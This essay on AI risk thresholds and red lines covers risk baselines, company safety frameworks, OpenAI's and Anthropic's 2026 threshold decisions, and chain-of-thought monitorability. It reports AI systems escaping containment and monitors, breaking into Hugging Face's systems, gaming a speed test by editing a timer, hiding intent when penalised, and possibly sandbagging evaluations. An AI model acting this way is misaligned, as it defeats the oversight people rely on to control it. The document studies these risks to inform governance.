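The tolerance in the invented example covered *extra* attacks, so it was a limit on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. A limit can also be set on absolute, or total, risk. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, and it excludes attacks that would have happened without the model. Tse and colleagues apply it to models whose weights anyone can download, reasoning that releasing such a model adds little danger if it only repeats what cheap existing tools already do. Koessler and colleagues also favour it for risks that existed before AI, provided the increase is measured in absolute numbers, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

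To measure how much risk a new model adds, a company must choose a baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models of 2023, its own previous model, or its competitors' current models. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They warn that if the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

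In the example of the ten groups of attackers, suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 0.02 expected attacks a year to the level its predecessors have already reached. Five models that each add the full amount would raise the expected number from 0.01 to 0.11 a year, although every one met the limit. Measuring the increase from the original 0.01 would stop the second such model. If the rule instead let each model increase its predecessor's level of risk by 20 per cent, ten models could multiply the risk by about six.

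In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 companies with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, openly or by implication. Some reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They reason that an attacker would use the rival's model instead.

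Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. It also fails for accidents, which increase with the number of users. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, releasing a second model like it could double the danger. They observe that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but require the new ones to be at least as safe.

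A fixed baseline has its own drawbacks. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that moving baselines can produce "risk creep", but adds that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer whose rivals ignore it. A fixed baseline will also become harder to measure, because as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, fewer attacks will show what they could have achieved without it.

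These problems are good reasons to report both figures. The marginal figure measures what one company's decision would change, and a comparison with a fixed date measures how far the whole industry has moved. A red line meant to cap total risk should use the fixed-date comparison, because only that can show that total risk has passed a tolerable level.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using a Bayesian network to bring some of the missing factors back into a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables to the things they influence. Each variable has a set of possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the rest.

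To build a network, the researchers start with a threshold in words, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, and break it down until each part is a variable that someone could estimate. Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. In the illustrative network, variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters determine the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The estimates would come from capability tests, records of past attacks and expert opinion, with more confident experts given more weight.

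The paper gathers some evidence that could go into such a network. In one study, people clicked on 54 per cent of phishing messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts and far above the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, though that rise alone does not show how much AI contributed.

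Jackson and colleagues built only small trial networks and did not set a final threshold. A simplified network shows how a threshold might work. The click rates below come from the experiment, but the filter rates are invented.

| Type of phishing email | Chance of passing the filter | Chance of a click if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 12% |
| Written by capable AI | 30% | 54% |

If AI writes 20 per cent of phishing emails, the chance that any one of them succeeds is

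0.2 × 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.042, or 4.2 per cent.

Suppose the limit on the success rate is 10 per cent. Under the network, the line would fall where AI writes about 59 per cent of phishing emails. But if better filters let through only 10 per cent of the AI-written emails, the success rate could never exceed 5.4 per cent, even if AI wrote every phishing email. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so a capability threshold could not reflect the difference in risk.

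The network can also be used to work backwards from successful emails to their source. With the original filters and a 20 per cent share, AI would have written about 77 per cent of the emails that succeed (0.0324 divided by 0.042). An investigator could compare that figure with real cases and correct the estimates if the two differed.

Real networks would be much harder to build. A variable with ten two-state causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

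### Are the estimates good enough?

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the results of risk models. Small changes in poorly known inputs can reverse a model's conclusions, as changing the number of groups did in the invented example. Most risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Correcting for this takes a lot of work because the number of possible pairwise connections grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

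Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way because there is no record of AI catastrophes, and thresholds are meant to prevent the events that would create one. Companies may exploit this uncertainty by producing conveniently low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to manipulate the overall estimate.

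Refusing to estimate the risk does not remove the uncertainty, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down. A written estimate can also be corrected. If the company has assumed ten groups of attackers, a critic with evidence of 100 can recalculate the limit, which would be impossible if the company had promised only to prevent "meaningful" help to attackers. Even a poor risk model can show which facts matter most, and risk models that give different estimates of the total damage may still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most.

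This is a convincing argument for making the estimates, but a less convincing one for using them to set a red line. Two honest analysts could disagree tenfold about the number of attackers, and a developer would have an incentive to prefer the lower figure. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them. If an estimate exceeded the tolerance, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

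The estimates are more useful for stopping a model than for clearing one. Any risk model covers only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so workshop participants thought that many current methods give a lower bound on the total risk. If a sound estimate of a few paths to disaster already exceeds the tolerance, adding the missing paths can only raise it further. An estimate below the tolerance is much weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable, because the danger may come from a path that nobody included.

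## What happened to the thresholds AI companies set for themselves?

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, and other companies followed, many after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company watches for and what it will do if a model acquires one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had met one of their own thresholds, so what they did can now be compared with what they promised.

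### Scoring the promises

In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

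| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the standard draws on aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The gap between the two columns is harder to excuse, because each of those better practices already appeared in at least one AI company's documents.

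Several of the weaknesses directly affect red lines. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and the frameworks often left unclear who would make the final decision. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role, but the other frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, did not. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

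The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it commits to in writing. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last. In February 2026, Anthropic, which scored highest, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### OpenAI's line on self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" threshold, which triggers stronger safeguards, and a "Critical" threshold. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

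OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI names two signs of this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. That could mean a generation every four weeks, and the pace must hold "sustainably for several months".

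OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more complete than the Beijing statement. It names a property, a value, a consequence and a condition for lifting the halt, but no test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the line also comes much too late. The leading indicator is met only when a model already does research better than the best humans, and the lagging indicator only after months of very fast progress.

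The post takes "several months" to mean six and concludes that research would make roughly three years' worth of progress before the halt. But six months at five times the normal speed is 30 months of progress, or two and a half years; seven months would give almost three. The post also assumes that research jumps overnight from normal speed to five times that speed and then gets no faster, which is generous to OpenAI. The table shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

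| Speed of research compared with 2024 | Time that passes | Progress at the 2024 pace | Does the lagging indicator register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times, for 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | Yes |
| Five times, for 7 months | 7 months | 2.9 years | Yes |
| Rises steadily to five times over a year, then stays there for 6 months | 18 months | 5.5 years | Yes |
| Four times, for a year | 12 months | 4 years | No |

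The last row is the most worrying because a company could make four years of progress in one year without reaching the lagging indicator. According to the post, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up as its threshold.

It may also be impossible to tell when research has become five times faster. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. The post cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that pretraining methods take somewhere between 4.5 and 14.3 months to double in efficiency, and suggests that a fivefold speed-up might therefore already be within the margin of error. That slightly overstates the uncertainty. If researchers knew the old and new paces only that precisely, they would usually measure a true fivefold speed-up as between twofold and elevenfold, so they could distinguish it from no speed-up but not from a doubling.

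The post's other main complaint is that OpenAI evaluates its own models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations helped assess its biological and cybersecurity capabilities, but none assessed self-improvement. The post proposes that an independent body should order a halt once a model's "time horizon" passes two months. METR defines the time horizon as the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A good researcher needs about two months to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

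The post concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. Its proposal still adds a test and an independent judge, the two biggest things missing from OpenAI's line. The test would be expensive, since someone would have to devise tasks that take people two months and check how long they take. Success on such tasks is also only a proxy for the ability to speed up research.

No public rating has yet put an OpenAI model over this line. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it rated the stronger version, Astra, High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The next threshold in that area, Critical, requires a halt but has no published test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations for Critical capability in biology and in cybersecurity, but its only such section for self-improvement covers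 the High threshold.

### Astra and the cybersecurity threshold

The model that reached a Critical threshold in the summer of 2026 did so in cybersecurity. A model is Critical in that category if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents running on a different model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red line. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed to the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires before development can continue.

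On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

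Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the wider slowdown that Segerie urged Anthropic to match. Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run, OpenAI kept a significant number of other Astra jobs on hold. Some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

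This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. But OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later. Development therefore continued between the formal finding and the release.

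Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads its framework. Calvin read it as requiring OpenAI to *implement* safeguards before it continued. The rule itself requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described stricter controls the day after it first concluded that Astra might be Critical, so on the most literal reading, the required halt might have lasted less than a day. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which supports Calvin's reading but leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient.

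In practice, OpenAI treated "halt further development" as "halt the work that lacks the new controls", a much narrower promise than most readers would have expected. It may also be a sensible one, because a complete halt would have stopped safety testing too, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. OpenAI also deserves credit for acting when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof.

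It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. The August announcement gave both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons, while the September one said the two-week pause came after the break-in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason, that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The threshold's clearest effects were the extra controls on Astra and a later release.

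To support releasing Astra, OpenAI cited a large improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59 per cent. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes escape the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

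Astra was safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but Sol was below the Critical threshold, and a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to be equally safe. OpenAI had not stated its risk tolerance, so nobody outside the company could check whether 91.5 per cent was enough, even allowing for the model's other layers of protection.

OpenAI made that decision internally. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. That August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety. Under either arrangement, the company judges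 its own model shortly before a launch, which precommitment is supposed to avoid.

### The September pause

Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and OpenAI's emergency stop failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

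OpenAI began this pause because a safeguard had visibly failed, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. It resumed after changing how it trains models, and described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

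These rules are more concrete than the Critical thresholds. An inspector could check whether a training cluster has an internet connection, or time the shutdown, without deciding whether a model is superhuman. The rules limit the damage a model can do during training, but they do not limit how capable the next model may be.

During the pause, OpenAI also proposed a stronger condition for continuing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer. For now, OpenAI calls full safety cases "aspirational" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for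 aircraft or nuclear plants.

### Anthropic's thresholds

One of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, concerned whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document it published with the model in 2026, reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, meaning it scored too high for them to provide useful evidence that it was below the threshold.

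Anthropic relied mainly on a survey instead. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, given three months of better tools, the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do so already. Anthropic then went back to the other five and found that they had either misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

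Checking those five answers was reasonable, since several seemed to contradict other things the same people had said. But Anthropic did not describe similar interviews with the other eleven, so the second round could only lower the count. Earlier surveys went only to heavy users of the company's models, while this one included general research and infrastructure staff, who may have had less experience of what the model could do.

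Anthropic kept this threshold unchanged but measured it differently. The new method is harder for outsiders to check, because an outside evaluator can repeat an automated test if the company provides access, but cannot easily repeat a conversation between Anthropic and its employees. Anthropic also predicted in the system card that such assessments would become much more ambiguous.

The removal of the unilateral pause commitment in February was a more direct change. The argument for such a change is that if a careful developer stops alone, developers with weaker safeguards will set the pace, and the careful one will lose influence over how the technology develops. This argument is serious, but it was just as available when the company made the promise. If a commitment applies only when rivals also stop, each company is left waiting for the others, which is the problem a shared red line is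 meant to solve.

A public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of the February decision. The signatories also objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. Whether or not it was right, that conclusion now rested on Anthropic's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

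In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

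Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its policy, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

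METR's estimate looks close to the twofold speed-up that the LessWrong post attributes to Anthropic, but the two are not directly comparable. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, from a baseline that already included some AI assistance, while research also involves vaguer work such as choosing which problems to pursue. A twofold speed-up is also far below OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold one. If both companies were making the same progress, Anthropic could declare its threshold met while OpenAI had years of development left before it had to stop.

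A threshold that counts expected progress gives an earlier warning than OpenAI's, because nobody has to wait several months to confirm it, but it relies more on the company's own forecasts. METR could examine some of Anthropic's evidence, but the public could not, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up. Anthropic had also given up its commitment to pause unilaterally, so the threshold is no longer a red line: meeting it triggers precautions but does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

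### When is it right to rewrite a rule?

OpenAI first wrote its thresholds when no model was close to reaching them, so it probably got some things wrong. The Hugging Face break-in showed one gap in the framework. OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had rated Critical, so the agents responsible for the break-in had not reached that level. A rule that required the strictest controls only for Critical models would not have covered them. After the incident, OpenAI tightened its rules in response to what it had learned, requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, starting with models as capable as Sol.

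The revision of April 2025 is harder to defend on those grounds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The revised policy would let OpenAI release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change, kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judged that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Experts were split over the revision as a whole, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it. However, the clause about rivals is a response to competition, not to any discovery that the models were safer than expected.

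In the same revision, OpenAI moved self-replication, one of the Beijing red lines, from the risks with thresholds to a category for further research. OpenAI said its account of how the harm would occur was not yet mature enough. This may be honest, but it means the company removed a threshold because it did not yet know how to define it, and anyone who thinks the danger is real will see that as a reason to be more cautious in the meantime.

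SaferAI's researchers found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend change logs that give reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change corrects a commitment or weakens it. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a change log. Timing also matters, because a company that revises a threshold just as a model reaches it will find it difficult to show that the model was not the reason. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), less than two weeks after it found that Astra might be Critical. In November it was still rating new models under the old labels, so the announcement did not immediately remove the line that Astra had crossed.

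One solution would be to apply any looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change, unless an independent body agrees to an exception. Stating thresholds as numbers would also help, because anyone could then compare the old and new limits, as they can with limits on the risk from rocket launches. That comparison isn't possible when a company promises only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

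## What would a rule that reasoning stay legible and faithful require?

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra rely heavily on automated monitors that read the model's chain of thought. If a later model stops writing its reasoning in words, or writes something misleading, those monitors will miss things however well the company has worded its capability thresholds. Some safety researchers therefore want a red line that protects readable reasoning. Its drafters must first decide which property of the reasoning to protect.

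### Legible, faithful or monitorable

Suppose a company asks a model to speed up a slow program, and the model alters the timer so that the program only looks faster. Its chain of thought might be legible but unfaithful, describing an ordinary improvement to the code in clear English when the decision to alter the timer came from computation that the model never wrote down. Alternatively, the model might plan the change in its chain of thought using symbols and clipped fragments that nobody else can decode, which would make the reasoning faithful but illegible.

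Or the chain might contain a single relevant line, "timer file is writable, edit that". This is incomplete, because it leaves out how the model found the file and why it gave up on the real task, but a monitor could still raise the alarm. Monitorability is how well an observer can use what it sees to infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour. It depends on the observer and the question as well as on the model. The same chain of thought might reliably reveal sabotage but nothing about bias in a loan decision.

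A rule requiring complete faithfulness would ban every existing model, because every model does some of its computation without writing it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a chain of thought can be valuable for safety without being a full record of the model's reasoning. A workable rule would therefore protect monitorability and require only as much legibility and faithfulness as monitoring needs.

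### Why models write their reasoning down

The paper by Korbak and colleagues, published in July 2025 and revised that December, has 41 authors, including Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It gives two reasons to expect useful reasoning in the text. A model may need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones even when it doesn't need to.

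The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Within the stack, information moves only upwards. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a model has L layers and a problem takes N steps that must happen one after another, with each layer doing one step, the model must write at least

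N/L − 1 tokens.

For example, if a problem took 10,000 such steps, a model with 100 layers would have to write at least 99 tokens to solve it. A model with 200 layers would have to write at least 49, and one with 10,000 layers would not have to write any. Real chains of thought are far longer than these minimums, but the example shows why the amount of computation between tokens matters so much.

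If the worst things a model could do require long planning, and the model plans in ordinary language, a monitor can look for signs of those plans in the model's written reasoning. Both conditions could fail. The need for long planning implies only that some information must pass through the text, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words roughly as people do, because the models learned to in pretraining. A model might also write down only the parts of a plan that look innocent. And some harmful acts take little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

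Monitoring supports a weaker conclusion when a model only tends to think out loud than when it needs to. Models caught misbehaving have written "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such a line is important evidence, but its absence shows little, because the model was free to leave it out. Nobody knows how many of monitoring's successes so far came from models needing to think out loud and how many from habit.

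In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective for detecting misbehavior than watching actions and outputs alone. Their monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it was watching, which is encouraging for efforts to oversee systems more capable than their overseers.

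Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers train models today. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't push models to make their reasoning look innocent. But it doesn't push them to keep to ordinary English either, and earlier language models trained this way drifted from it. The opportunity could also shrink if developers start to reward tidy or inoffensive reasoning, if they adopt designs that can reason at length without text, or if a model detects that its reasoning is being read and changes what it writes.

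The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them alongside other evidence, but it does not propose a red line. In one of its examples, a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in the model's behavior.

### Three ways to write the rule

A rule could restrict a model's design, the way developers train it, or the result they must achieve.

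| | Limit on designs | Ban on training practices | Minimum monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector checks | The most computation the model can do between tokens | The code and records that determine rewards | How often a monitor catches planned misbehaviour |
| Clarity | High, once there is an agreed number | High for direct rewards, low for indirect pressure | Only as good as the test |
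| Likely evasion | Train at a low setting and raise it later | Shape the reasoning through the final answers | Train on the test, or build a model that recognises it |
| Main cost | Cheaper or stronger designs | Useful supervision of reasoning | Repeated testing, and failure after the training bill is paid |

The difficulty with a limit on designs is choosing the number. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online technical analysis, discusses a definition by Fabien Roger of Anthropic, under which a model relies mainly on text if every chain of more than 100,000 serial operations (operations that must happen in sequence) passes through readable words. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a developer could run a model like GPT-3 through its layers 250 times per token and still comply. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute consulted experts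 on the theory of circuits and reported that limiting the length of these chains achieves little unless the limit is very low.

Two estimates in the same analysis show how much the choice of depth limit depends on which risk it is meant to address. In experiments with open-weight models, 1.3 times as many layers were enough to double the length of task a model could do without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would let a model do tasks about six times as long, so even a limit at twice today's depth would be lax. The other estimate is that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test would take six to eight times as many layers, which makes the same limit look cautious. Both estimates are rough, and repeating the same layers probably helps a model less than adding new ones.

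A ban on training practices needs no such number. It would mainly prohibit computing any reward from the chain of thought. The evidence for this prohibition comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intent. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a similar rule within OpenAI. The company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to clean it up.

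Indirect pressure is harder to prohibit. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look better too. If human raters see the reasoning, it can influence their scores. A developer who uses a monitor to find and fix cheating in successive training runs may end up selecting for models whose cheating the monitor misses. A ban broad enough to cover all this would forbid much of ordinary training. Developers can also breach the rule by accident. Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that it had accidentally put pressure on its models' reasoning.

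The ban might also rule out a useful safety method, since Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could make the model much safer. An exception for experiments on models that nobody will deploy would let researchers test this.

A minimum score would directly measure what people care about, which is whether a monitor catches sabotage. In a hypothetical test, a model commits sabotage in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 45 of the 50 while wrongly flagging 19 of the other 950. Its detection rate is 90 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent. The rule has to set limits for both rates, since a monitor that flagged every run would catch all the sabotage. It also has to specify the size of the test, because with only 50 cases of sabotage, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent.

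The rule must also specify what the monitor sees. Suppose a monitor that reads only the model's actions catches 85 per cent of misbehaviour, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 90. If the reasoning turned into gibberish, the combined score would fall by only five points. That may be acceptable if the only worry is visible sabotage, but not if a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model meant it. The rule should therefore include a separate score for monitoring the reasoning alone.

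OpenAI published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), so monitorability can be scored, though how far to trust a score is a separate question. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but that developing such measures and using them in training and deployment decisions seemed to have no significant downside.

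The score also covers causes that bans on new designs and direct rewards would not address. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise; models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

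The bans remain useful because a developer can check a design before paying to train it, while a score is available only after training. The most sensible rule would probably use the score to decide whether a model passes and the other two limits to keep developers from starting on the riskiest approaches. Failure need not have drastic consequences. Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to a version of the model saved earlier in training, before its reasoning deteriorated.

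### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times before producing any output, whereas an ordinary transformer sends it through its layers once. This looping is a form of latent reasoning, computation that the model never writes out as text. Some people want to ban the extreme form of latent reasoning, called "neuralese".

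Looped transformers are attractive because they are efficient. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, cites studies in which they matched standard transformers with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it has less need to.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the non-profit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face"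 (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Pachocki answered within hours. He did not deny that Astra used the technique, but said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in one pass. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder and said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Gizmodo reported that Korbak, by then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, likewise attributed the drop in monitorability to Astra's greater intelligence.

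If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down its reasoning on hard problems, and the first reports overstated the problem. A 32-layer model that runs through its layers twice does as many steps per token as a 64-layer model that runs through them once, and there is no obvious reason why its reasoning should be harder to monitor. But if OpenAI's explanation is right and greater intelligence reduces monitorability, the problem will come back with every better model, whatever its design.

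Greenblatt still worried that a developer might train a looped model cheaply with a small number of loops, then increase the number with little or no further training. Getting a deeper ordinary model, by contrast, requires training one at great expense. A depth limit would therefore have to apply to the greatest depth at which the looped model works well, rather than the depth in use when it is inspected.

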